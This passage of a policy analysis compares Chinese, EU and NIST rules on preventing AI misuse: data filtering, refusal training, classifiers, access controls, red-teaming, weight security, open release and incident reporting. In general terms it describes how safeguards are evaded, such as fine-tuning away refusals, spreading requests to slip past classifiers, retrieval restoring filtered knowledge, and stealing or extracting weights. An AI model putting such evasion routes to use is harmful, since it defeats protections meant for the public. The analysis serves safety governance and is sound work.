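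A safeguard against AI misuse can be written as a named measure, such as keeping weapons data out of the training set, or as a required result, such as making sure attackers cannot get useful help with weapons from the model.

### Where each text stands

The clearest named measure is Chinese. In Framework 2.0, TC260 advises developers to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons out of training, according to Sheehan and Singer's analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2025). DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), a law firm's summary of version 1.0, reports that TC260 had already told developers they must not train on such data. Version 1.0 also had a chart matching risks to measures for addressing them. Neither version is binding, despite the strict wording.

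The Chinese filing tests require a result instead of naming measures. Providers must reach a set refusal rate but can choose how. But the refusal rate is a poor measure of how much an attacker could learn, so a required result can be as poorly matched to the risk as a named measure.

The Code mostly requires a result. Signatories' safeguards must be "appropriate", which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as attempts to trick the model or retrain it. How robust they need to be depends partly on how the company releases the model. The Code gives eight examples, including filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users, but none is compulsory. The example about training data concerns data that might lead to undesirable behaviour, such as a model misrepresenting its own reasoning, and does not mention weapons.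 A signatory could therefore train on everything TC260 wants developers to leave out, provided its other safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether the method is accepted best practice, the state of the art or something newer. Signatories recognise that they will often need at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. They also recognise that a more efficient method deserves wider use if a company can show it works at least as well.

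The Code combines the two kinds of rule to protect a model from theft. It lists specific security measures, and a signatory that does not follow one must use an alternative that achieves the same objective.

NIST's misuse draft lists safeguards that developers can choose from. They can improve the model's training, detect and block misuse, limit access, release the model in stages, work with others such as DNA suppliers, or change or delay development. They can also substitute their own practices, in which case NIST suggests documenting them in similar detail and explaining why they work as well or better. This resembles a required result, except that each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate.

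| Provision | What it fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Framework, training data | The measure: exclude sensitive weapons data | What counts as sensitive; how thoroughly to filter |
| Chinese filing tests | The result: a 95% refusal rate | How to reach it |
| The Code, safety | The result: safeguards robust enough to keep the risk acceptable | Which safeguards to use; where to set its risk tiers |
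| The Code, security | A list of measures | Substitutes that achieve the same objective |
| NIST misuse draft | Neither; a menu of measures | Which to use, and how much risk to accept |

### Filtering the training data

Developers usually filter training data by searching the whole collection for suspicious terms, then having a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) judge the documents that contain them. They remove the documents that look dangerous before training starts. Filtering is attractive because an attacker can't trick a model into revealing something it never learned.

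NIST also suggests filtering training data but describes three limits. A model may infer facts about a dangerous agent from the other biology it has learned. Someone who steals the weights can train the model on the missing data. Filtering can also hinder researchers who need the same knowledge for good purposes.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and removed text related to biological threats from the training data for some of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute. Test answers suggested that the filtered models knew much less about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

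O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on text about biological threats. The filtering still had a substantial effect after up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the text of a few thousand books. They report that safeguards added after the main training had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps. NIST's worry about retraining is therefore valid, but an attacker might need a lot of suitable text and some time.

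This is good evidence for TC260's advice as long as the attacker has to rely on what the model learned in training. But when O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing information at the time of use, for example through a search tool, the filtered models could use it. Many chatbots can now search the web, so a company that filters its training data and then connects the model to a search engine may lose part of the protection that filtering provided.

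TC260's warning about retrieval covers this route, and China Daily quotes its concern that extremists or terrorists could "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" such weapons. A developer that follows the exclusion rule would therefore also have to control what the model can retrieve.

The experiment has other limits. The models were small compared with the leading models of 2026, and a larger model may infer more from the data that remains after filtering. The test questions measured knowledge, not whether a model could help a novice in a laboratory. The study also covered only biology, so it does not show that filtering would work as well for chemical weapons or missiles.

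Filtering seems even less promising for hacking, which is not among the high-risk fields in TC260's exclusion rule. Programmers learn to write secure code partly by studying how attackers break insecure code. A developer that removed all of this material would probably end up with an assistant that is worse at programming and at helping defenders.

How much a developer should filter out also depends on what counts as "sensitive". TC260 presumably does not expect developers to remove all of nuclear physics. A developer could claim to have followed the rule whether it filtered out only a few notorious documents or most of virology.

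Chinese developers already have reasons to screen their training data. *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is a draft standard for the data that companies use to train generative models. The draft's concept of safety includes both people's physical safety and the censorship of content that criticises Communist Party rule. China issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had not found a public copy of the full text when it published the translation. A company that screens for political content already has much of the software it needs to remove weapons data. It would still need specialists to recognise dangerous laboratory protocols, because a filter for political criticism would miss them.

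### Refusal training and classifiers

In refusal training, a developer adjusts a model's weights using harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, so that the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. The model keeps what it learned earlier, so a rephrased request can still get an answer.

Further training can also weaken refusals. NIST warns that when a service lets customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own data, some could use this to make it refuse less often. Developers can try training methods that make refusals harder to remove, or machine unlearning, which aims to reduce the harmful knowledge a model already has. All of these measures become less reliable once the weights are public.

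Classifiers are separate from the model. One may screen the user's request and another the model's answer, and the system blocks the exchange if either looks dangerous enough. Screening the answer helps when someone has disguised the request, because the dangerous content may be easier to recognise once the model has written it out. A developer can also update a classifier without retraining the model. But an attacker who spreads a project over many ordinary-looking questions may never trigger a classifier.

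Classifiers also flag some harmless requests. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, and 20 of them are attempts to get help with a weapon. A classifier that catches 95% of the attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else will flag 19 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the company blocks them all, it will mostly frustrate students, doctors and biologists. If staff check them instead, they will have to read more than 500 conversations for each real attempt they find. The company could set the classifier to flag less, but then it would miss more of the attempts.

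Developers usually combine safeguards for this reason, and NIST recommends doing so at several stages of development. If one attack in ten gets past the refusals and one in twenty gets past the classifier, only one in 200 gets past both, assuming the two fail independently. But a disguise that works on the model could also work on the classifier. In the worst case, every attack that beats the classifier also beats the refusals, and one in twenty succeeds. A company that multiplies its safeguards' failure rates may therefore underestimate the overall failure rate by up to a factor of ten.

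### Access controls for three classes of capability

Filtering and refusals treat a vaccine researcher the same as a terrorist, but access controls can distinguish between them. For chemistry and biology, NIST suggests different controls for each of its three classes of capability, from those with many legitimate uses to those with almost none.

| Class | Examples | Suggested controls |
|---|---|---|
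| Mixed dual-use | Reviewing literature, planning experiments | Basic identity checks and monitoring |
| High-impact dual-use | Troubleshooting laboratory work, automating it, designing agents on a computer | Proof of affiliation with an institution, plus stronger monitoring and detection |
| Predominantly harmful | Turning an agent into a weapon, getting around biosecurity controls | Highly restricted access, strong security, continuous monitoring and comprehensive safeguards |

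NIST presents the controls as an example of what each class "may merit", and even the mildest would noticeably affect many users. Almost every biology student reviews literature, and a developer that applied the table literally would have to check the identity of someone who wanted help with an essay on vaccines.

The boundaries between the classes can also be hard to find. NIST's mixed class includes developing a new protocol and filling in missing details by comparison with other agents, while its high-impact class includes writing step-by-step laboratory instructions. A conversation could easily move from one class to the other within a few messages, and the new protocol isn't obviously less dangerous than the instructions. A developer might do better to apply the stricter controls whenever a conversation comes close to the boundary.

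NIST thinks that basic restrictions and user verification can manage many chemical and biological risks because they keep out unsophisticated actors. This makes sense for the lone novice in its threat profiles, who has no laboratory or employer to cite when asked for credentials. The controls are weaker against the other individual NIST describes, who has a doctorate in a relevant field and may work at a real institution and pass every check. Against that person, the developer has to rely on monitoring or on withholding the most harmful capabilities from nearly everyone.

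Verification also shifts some of the burden onto legitimate users. A researcher at a famous university can prove their affiliation in minutes. An independent scientist, or someone at a small institute in a country whose institutions the company doesn't recognise, may lose access even though the tools would help them more. The company has little commercial reason to spend time on such cases.

NIST has no similar table for cyberattacks, where proof of a user's job would not show that they had permission to test a particular system.

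### Checking compliance

The usual argument for named measures, that an inspector can check them, is only partly true of data exclusion. Suppose a collection of one billion documents originally contains 100,000 sensitive ones. If the company had filtered nothing, an inspector who read a random sample of 10,000 documents should expect to find one sensitive document, and would have a 37% chance of finding none. A clean sample would therefore be weak evidence that the company had filtered the data.

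The inspector could ask the company how its filter works or, if the company allowed it, run an independent classifier over the whole collection. NIST suggests publishing the filtering criteria where possible, which would help. Questioning the finished model about the subjects the company claims to have removed would probably reveal more, but the inspector would then be testing a result, even though the rule names a measure.

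Required results are difficult to check in a different way, because somebody has to attack the safeguards. For this red-teaming, NIST advises developers to set a definite goal and a measure of success, choose people for their ability to achieve the goal, and reward them if they do. It also advises giving the red team at least as much information as an attacker would have, and says developers can waive their terms of service so that team members do not risk losing their accounts or facing legal action.

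Testers may not be able to attempt the dangerous task itself, so NIST recommends a substitute that is at least as easy. If they fail at an easier task, a comparable attacker would probably fail at the real one, whereas failing at a harder task would prove little. Real attackers may also have more time than the testers. To make up for this, the developer can divide the job into parts or give the testers more access to the model.

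A company can still get the result it wants by hiring a mediocre red team and ending the tests after a week. NIST warns against conflicting incentives and recommends some independence from the developer, but this advice is optional. In the EU, signatories must describe every safeguard to the AI Office, explain how it meets the standard and state its limitations. They must also compare the risk with the safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. Officials can at least see from that comparison how heavily the company relies on its safeguards.

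Named measures are open to a different kind of token compliance. A developer could delete every document that contains one of 50 chosen words and announce that it had excluded weapons data. The deletion might be useful, but no one would know whether it had made the model less dangerous.

### Keeping up with attackers and protecting research

Named measures go out of date more easily than required results. TC260 had the exclusion rule in 2024 and kept it in 2025, when it also warned about retrieval. TC260 can add measures whenever it revises the Framework, but someone must first notice the problem and persuade a committee.

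A rule that safeguards must withstand attack becomes stricter as attacks improve, without anyone rewriting it. If attackers find a new way around refusals in June, a safeguard that was good enough in March may no longer be. The disadvantage is that developers can't know in advance exactly what will satisfy the regulator. A large company can keep a team of testers and update its classifiers every week, as NIST's advice on adaptable defences would suggest, but a small one may prefer a list of required measures.

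Required results should usually hinder legitimate research less than named measures, because the developer can choose the safeguard that does the least damage. A developer that can reliably block dangerous requests does not need to remove virology from the training data, but a strict exclusion rule would force it to. That rule may hinder research less than it seems to, because approved researchers can give a filtered model the papers they need. O'Brien and colleagues found this to be a weakness of filtering, but it would be useful here if the company controlled who could supply documents on those subjects.

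However, developers may respond to a required result by blocking too much. A company that worries more about the regulator than about frustrating biologists will set its classifiers cautiously. The Chinese filing tests partly guard against this by limiting how often a model may refuse harmless questions. The Code only encourages precise safeguards that preserve beneficial abilities, so a signatory could meet its safety duties with a model that refuses most questions about viruses.

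The Code's approach to theft could also work for misuse. A regulator could make data filtering the default for the most dangerous biological material and let a developer use another measure if the developer showed that it protected equally well against a competent red team. This would give small companies a clear instruction to follow while still letting large ones invent something better. But officials would need enough expertise to judge whether the substitute was as good, and they would have to apply the same test to filtered models that can search the web.

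## Model weights: protection from theft and open release

Nearly all of these safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests, close suspicious accounts and fix safeguards that fail. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on private machines, where the company cannot see their requests, and can retrain it to stop refusing them. When CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, it noted that users who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist prompts designed to bypass them.

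Model weights get out when someone steals them or the developer publishes them. American, European and Chinese officials all advise developers to prevent theft, but none forbids publication outright, and two of the three governments encourage it.

### Protection from theft

Each signatory to the Code sets a "Security Goal" stating which attackers its security must be able to stop. The Code requires the goal to cover insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any others the signatory should expect given its models' current and likely future capabilities. It does not name foreign intelligence services. A company with a leading model could hardly claim that no state would want to steal it, but the wording lets the company decide how capable a spy to prepare for.

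Under the Code's security measures, signatories keep a register of every device that stores weights, encrypt those weights and decrypt them only in temporary memory. They review who has access to the weights at least every six months, and they run background checks on staff who might gain access.

A company can also limit how fast data leaves the system. The weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, take up about 1.4 terabytes. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need about 140 days to copy them all, which gives the company a good chance of noticing.

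A model is exempt from the whole security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption applies the idea of marginal risk, since a criminal gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. The commitment also ends once the signatory publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

The exemption is harder to apply when one model is stronger than another in some subjects but weaker in others. In November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that, in Moonshot's own tests, the model beats GPT-6 Astra on several coding and general knowledge benchmarks. Moonshot also says it is weaker than the best closed models at hacking. If OpenAI stopped protecting Astra's weights because a free model writes better code, a thief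 could still gain a more capable hacking tool. Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim to reduce systemic risk, so the exemption should apply only when the free model is at least as capable in the dangerous subjects too.

The exemption also does not account for tampering. The same commitment covers checks for sabotage of a model's training, and an intruder who plants a hidden weakness can harm the model's users even if a better model is freely available. The AI Act's cybersecurity duty has no such exemption, so a provider would be unwise to drop all protection.

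NIST's Objective 3 is to protect the model from unauthorised access "if necessary". The developer first judges how much misuse a theft would allow, considering both outsiders and its own staff, and may hire testers to try to break in. If the risk is serious, NIST suggests limiting access to the weights or requiring two people to approve it. NIST also advises halting development if a confidential model can't be kept safe. This is arguably stricter than anything in the Code's security commitment, but developers are free to ignore it.

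NIST also defines unauthorised access to include both stealing the weights and obtaining other information, such as the model's code, that would substantially help someone recreate the model. It warns of extraction attacks, in which an attacker learns enough from a model's answers to copy some of its abilities, even if the weights are encrypted.

TC260 listed theft and tampering in version 1.0 of the Chinese Framework, mainly because of concerns about lost intellectual property, leaked trade secrets and unreliable output. A developer worried about those harms would take many of the same precautions as one worried about misuse, but would have less reason to give extra protection to a commercially unimportant model that is unusually good at biology.

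### Rules and advice on publishing weights

The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. A provider that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk must still assess and reduce the model's risks.

The largest open models probably fall into this category. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each token, a word or piece of a word) times the number of training tokens. The security company Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives 104 billion active parameters for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. A model of that size passes the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations after training on about 16 trillion tokens, roughly the number Moonshot reported using for a smaller model in 2025.

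A signatory's safeguards must withstand retraining. So if a company can keep the risk acceptable only by filtering requests and monitoring accounts, it can sell access to the model but can't publish its weights.

The Code's duty to withdraw or recall a model that becomes too dangerous is of little use once the weights are public. The company can take down its download page, but it can't retrieve copies that others have already downloaded. It should therefore leave a larger safety margin for an open release than for one it can reverse.

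NIST recommends that developers consider offering a model through their own servers first, learning how people use it, and only then publishing the weights. It notes that developers' options for withdrawing a model after publishing its weights are "severely limited". It also recommends that red teams try each level of access an attacker might have, up to the weights, to find the lowest level that makes serious misuse possible. After publication, developers can still collect reports of misuse and ask hosting platforms to act against versions modified to cause harm.

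The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more favourable to open models. It called for a supportive environment for them, partly so that businesses and researchers abroad would build on American ones. Like NIST's misuse draft, the plan left the decision to publish to each developer, but it focused on how to encourage more releases, while the draft advises on when a release might be too dangerous.

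TC260 warns in Framework 2.0 that open-source models can be misused and that their flaws can spread to products built on them. Chinese companies nevertheless publish most of the strongest open models. According to a Stanford analysis summarised in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of model downloads from the hosting platform Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. In September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models on the platform were based on Chinese models.

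| Text | Theft of weights | Publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| The Code | Security required, unless a better model is already downloadable | Allowed if the risk is acceptable with safeguards that suit open release |
| NIST misuse draft | Security advised where a theft would allow serious misuse | Restricted access first; comparison with tools attackers already have |
| Chinese Framework | Theft and tampering listed as risks, mainly to business and reliability | Warning about misuse and inherited flaws |

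### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how long open models take to match closed ones at hacking. It pairs an open model with a closed one of roughly equal ability and counts the months between their release dates. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for most of 2025.

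The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in subjects such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking encryption. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The upper figure comes from simulated networks, including the 32-step range described earlier, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because there were fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it did not try to get the best possible performance from them.

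Safeguards hardly affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again. At advertised prices, a long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

Measuring a lag in months can obscure a large difference in ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that AISI and the American centre CAISI ran together in July. On the 32-step range, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

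The difference was clearer when the models had to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3's safeguards did not block its attempts. These results were preliminary, and the joint team based its estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on this one benchmark.

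The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI's own evaluation put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, with the gap widening. The article adds that an independent index shows a fairly steady gap and that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. AISI had put the same model only five months behind on its short cyber tasks. The two estimates differ partly because CAISI's also covers mathematics, science, programming and abstract reasoning.

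The suspicion about politics has some basis. When NIST announced CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, it quoted Commerce Secretary Lutnick saying that the report showed "American AI dominates". An official who wants to show that Chinese models are weak and dangerous has a reason to stress their low scores on ability and safety. The joint tests with AISI are more convincing in this respect because AISI, a British body, helped run them and had less interest in the result.

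The lag may change. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. A later test by Vals AI suggests open models may be getting close. According to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report, a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on two simulated company networks. OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81%. But the models were following multi-step instructions, so the test shows less about whether they could plan an attack themselves.

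None of these findings measures the lag in biology. AISI says its results cover only hacking, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gap of four to eight months for models' general abilities, based on outside data. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison, but this measures refusals, which a user can remove by training the model further.

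### Testing what an attacker could turn a model into

A developer that plans to publish a model needs to know how dangerous the model could become after someone modifies it. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate this by training the model as an attacker might. It gave the model a web browser and rewarded it for solving biological problems related to creating threats. It also rewarded the model for solving capture-the-flag hacking challenges.

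Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its High level for both risks. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing the weights.

This is a much better test of an open model than counting how often the original version refuses. It also makes the two comparisons a developer needs, with a fixed danger level and with what attackers can already download. Its weakness is that OpenAI could test only the training methods and tools of 2025, while attackers can use better ones as they appear, for as long as copies of the model exist.

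Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training set to make the model less dangerous, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). It first offered the model through its own service on 23 October and published the weights in November, which is much the same order that NIST recommends. For Kimi K3, Moonshot had planned to wait only 11 days between the two steps.

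The final version of K3.1 Pro solves 81% of the problems on a hard cyber benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions, according to Metro Libre. The restrictions doubled its failure rate, but it still solves most of the problems. Moonshot's figures don't show how much further training an attacker would need to restore the missing skill. The effects of removing training data tend to last longer than those of refusal training, but a test like OpenAI's would be needed to check whether they do here.

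### Arguments about openness

Open models have practical benefits. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient data to another company, and the supplier can't change or withdraw it. Researchers often need the weights to study how a model works and how its safeguards fail. The experiments on filtering biological data, for instance, required retraining models.

Open models also benefit defenders. In the Vals test, a simulated attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with an OpenAI model. Attackers get the same lower price, but the head of Vals thinks it gives defenders a strong incentive to use open models. A small company that can't afford a closed model, or can't get approval to use one, could still test its own network.

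Some arguments for open release are about competition and freedom. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that many hosts can offer the same open model, which pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government limits on open models would restrict innovation and liberty, and so do more harm than the models themselves. That is plausible for most models but less convincing for one that can break into company networks by itself, because Cato treats open models as a class and doesn't consider particular capabilities.

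The main argument against publishing model weights is that it can't be undone. Suppose researchers discover two weeks after a release that an ordinary-looking prompt gets a model to design a dangerous chemical or biological agent. If the weights are private, the developer can block the prompt the same day. If they are public, the developer can release a corrected version, but anyone who downloaded the original can keep using it.

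Supporters of openness often reply, in line with NIST's focus on marginal risk, that a new model adds little risk if a similar one is already freely available. This argument depends on which models count as similar. A closed model with working safeguards is less useful to an attacker than an open model of equal ability, so releasing the weights of a model that only matches closed ones may still add a lot of risk.

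Even if each developer fairly compares its new open model with the previous one, risk can accumulate across releases. Suppose each release raises novices' success rate at a hazardous laboratory step by two percentage points. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds almost nothing, yet after ten releases the success rate has risen by 20 points.

A developer could respond that holding back its own model would not undo the earlier releases, and that a rival would probably publish something similar within weeks. This is a reasonable answer for a single company's decision. But a government can make rules that affect all ten releases, so it should also compare each model with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in a given year. Neither NIST nor Samwald and colleagues suggest this comparison for open models.

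### Limits in one country and downloads from another

If the United States or the EU stopped its own developers from publishing dangerous models, people there could still download Chinese ones. Some governments also fund models built on Chinese models. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* cites Rakuten AI 3.0, which received money from Japan's national AI programme and turned out to be built on a DeepSeek model, and Singapore's Sea-Lion, which is built on Alibaba's Qwen.

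One proposal is for the United States to publish better models itself. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer open models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The institute admits that few models would be both strong enough to outperform Chinese models and safe enough to publish.

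Safer American models would help honest businesses, which might otherwise adopt a model that is easy to hijack. These models would do much less to prevent misuse, because an attacker will choose the most useful model with the weakest safeguards, and releasing a safer one doesn't remove that model from the internet.

Limits on closed models still delay misuse. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The newer model typically needed about 15 hours and $168. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A real company with a good security team would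 be harder to break into.

If open models continued to trail by four to seven months, one with hacking skills like those of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, would appear between January and April 2027. A thief who stole Astra's weights would make those skills available sooner. At least for cyberattacks, then, OpenAI's security gives defenders roughly the extra time between when a theft would have occurred and when a comparable open model is released. This helps only those who can patch their systems in that time.

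A model's size also slows some attackers down. A model as large as Kimi K3 needs at least 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights at four bits per parameter. A lone criminal is unlikely to own that much hardware and would probably rent it, which gives cloud companies some chance to notice misuse. But smaller models run on personal computers, and developers keep making them more capable.

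The length of the delay therefore depends partly on what China allows. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" at a conference in Shanghai, and newspapers took this as support for open models. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from an Australian research institute, cautions that the phrase is a political slogan from 2017 that covers more than publishing weights. Other parts of the government are more careful. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and the standards body has begun drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models.

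*China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought regulation might soon change as Chinese models caught up with the leading ones. But in late November, *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) was still celebrating the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, calling it the largest open-source model in the world.

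## Detecting misuse after release and reporting it

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can look for misuse that its tests and safeguards failed to prevent. Its findings may also matter to others. A hospital can prepare for an attack if warned, and a rival company may want to know that a customer banned elsewhere is looking for a new model.

In a hypothetical case, one customer uses several accounts over three weeks to have a model adapt malware for breaking into hospitals. An automated filter flags some of the requests, and the developer's staff work out that they come from the same person and close the accounts. A week later, a hospital loses access to its patient records in an attack that seems to involve the same malware.

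### Who has to look

In its misuse draft, NIST advises developers to monitor their own services and to ask hosting platforms and other distributors to do the same. It suggests scanning with cheap automated tools first and having people check what the tools flag, which saves money and protects privacy because staff read fewer conversations. It also advises developers to red-team the detection system periodically and to consider practising their response to an urgent case. NIST recommends that developers reward people who report flaws and promise not to sue outside researchers who look for them in good faith.

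Signatories to the Code must monitor their models after release, though they can largely choose how. Samwald and colleagues list anonymous reporting channels, privacy-preserving logs, and searches of public forums and known malware as possible methods. A signatory that offers its own chatbot must monitor the chatbot too. It must also review outside sources such as police reports, news stories and incident databases, and tell users and companies that build on its model where they can report an incident.

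These outside sources are especially important for open-weight models. If the attacker had used a downloaded model, its developer could have learned of the misuse only after investigators linked the malware to the model, and code often contains no clue about which model generated it.

### The European deadlines

The Code sets a deadline for the first report according to the harm that the model led to, directly or indirectly.

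| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the signatory knows, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved in an attack, not when the attack happens. A company that monitors badly may therefore get more time to report, but it would risk breaking its separate commitment to monitor.

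The initial report goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. It covers the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. An analysis of the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, can follow. The signatory updates an unresolved case at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The EU Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) specifies that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less reluctant to report.

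In the hospital case, the developer would have five days to report the attack from when it suspected that its model had helped. It would have two days if the hospital counted as critical infrastructure and the disruption was irreversible. Whether the disruption was irreversible could be hard to judge in two days, since the hospital might still be trying to restore its records from a backup.

The order of the deadlines is odd for biological weapons. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, the developer would have ten days to report the first death, twice as long as for a serious cyberattack. An outbreak can spread a long way in ten days, though investigators may need longer to connect an illness to a model than to trace an attack on a network. Signatories also commit to reporting "without undue delay", so a company that knew of the connection should not wait until the tenth day.

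The Code's reporting deadlines don't apply if a developer closes accounts used for malware before anyone attacks a hospital, or catches someone trying to make a weapon before anyone gets hurt. The Code calls these cases near misses, because a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and must reassess their safety framework if a near miss suggests that a risk is unacceptable. The AI Office might therefore learn about such a case eventually, through a revised framework or model report.

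That is a serious gap for CBRN risks, where a warning is most useful before the attack. A duty to report every suspicious conversation would be no better, because filters flag so many harmless conversations that officials could not read all the reports. A narrower duty could cover cases where the developer's staff have confirmed a credible attempt to cause mass harm.

### Reporting under NIST's draft

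Under NIST's draft, the developer decides which kinds of misuse to report. NIST recommends putting verified reports into a common format and sharing them with relevant third parties, such as incident databases and other developers. It sets no deadline and doesn't specifically tell developers to report to a government agency, though it suggests working with law enforcement to track misuse. Unless a state law required a report, the developer in the hospital case could follow the draft and still decide that this kind of misuse was not worth reporting.

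NIST's choice of recipients has one advantage over the Code's, because an attacker who loses their accounts will probably try another company's model, and that company could act on a warning at once. The Code doesn't require companies to warn each other, and the AI Office might not pass a warning on.

### Chinese reports within hours

China has much shorter deadlines, but they mostly apply to the organisation that suffers a cyberattack. The CAC's incident reporting measures took effect on 1 November 2025. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains that the measures standardise procedures for duties already set by other laws.

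The CAC sorts incidents into four levels, and the deadlines apply to the top three. The lowest of those three, "relatively major", includes incidents that disrupt critical infrastructure for at least ten minutes, expose the personal information of more than a million people or cause direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

An operator of critical infrastructure must report such an incident to both its supervising department and the police within one hour. Organisations under central government agencies have two hours, according to China Law Library's translation of the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. Other network operators have four hours to report to the provincial branch of the CAC. If the cause is still unclear, the operator can first report basic facts such as the time, place and damage. The operator then completes a full review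 within 30 days of resolving the incident.

A Chinese hospital might therefore have to report the attack within one to four hours of noticing it. But the hospital may not know that the attacker used an AI model, and the report isn't required to cover this. The authorities would learn about the damage quickly but might never find out that a model was involved.

It is less clear whether the model's developer would have to report. DLA Piper's *New stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025) describes an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and business applications in them. Attacks that use AI clearly qualify. But when a customer uses a model to write malware, the developer's own network is unharmed, and much of the information the report must include, such as the affected systems and existing protections, makes sense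 mainly for the victim. The measures also require operators to report suspected crimes to the police immediately. That requirement is part of the procedure for cybersecurity incidents, so it probably doesn't cover a user who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen.

China's interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, address misuse more directly. A provider that discovers a user doing something illegal must act against the user, keep records and report to the authorities. The measures don't set a fixed number of hours for reporting, but the duty applies even if no one has been harmed. In the hospital case, a Chinese provider would probably have had to report the malware accounts when it discovered them, a week before the attack, when the EU deadlines would not yet have applied.

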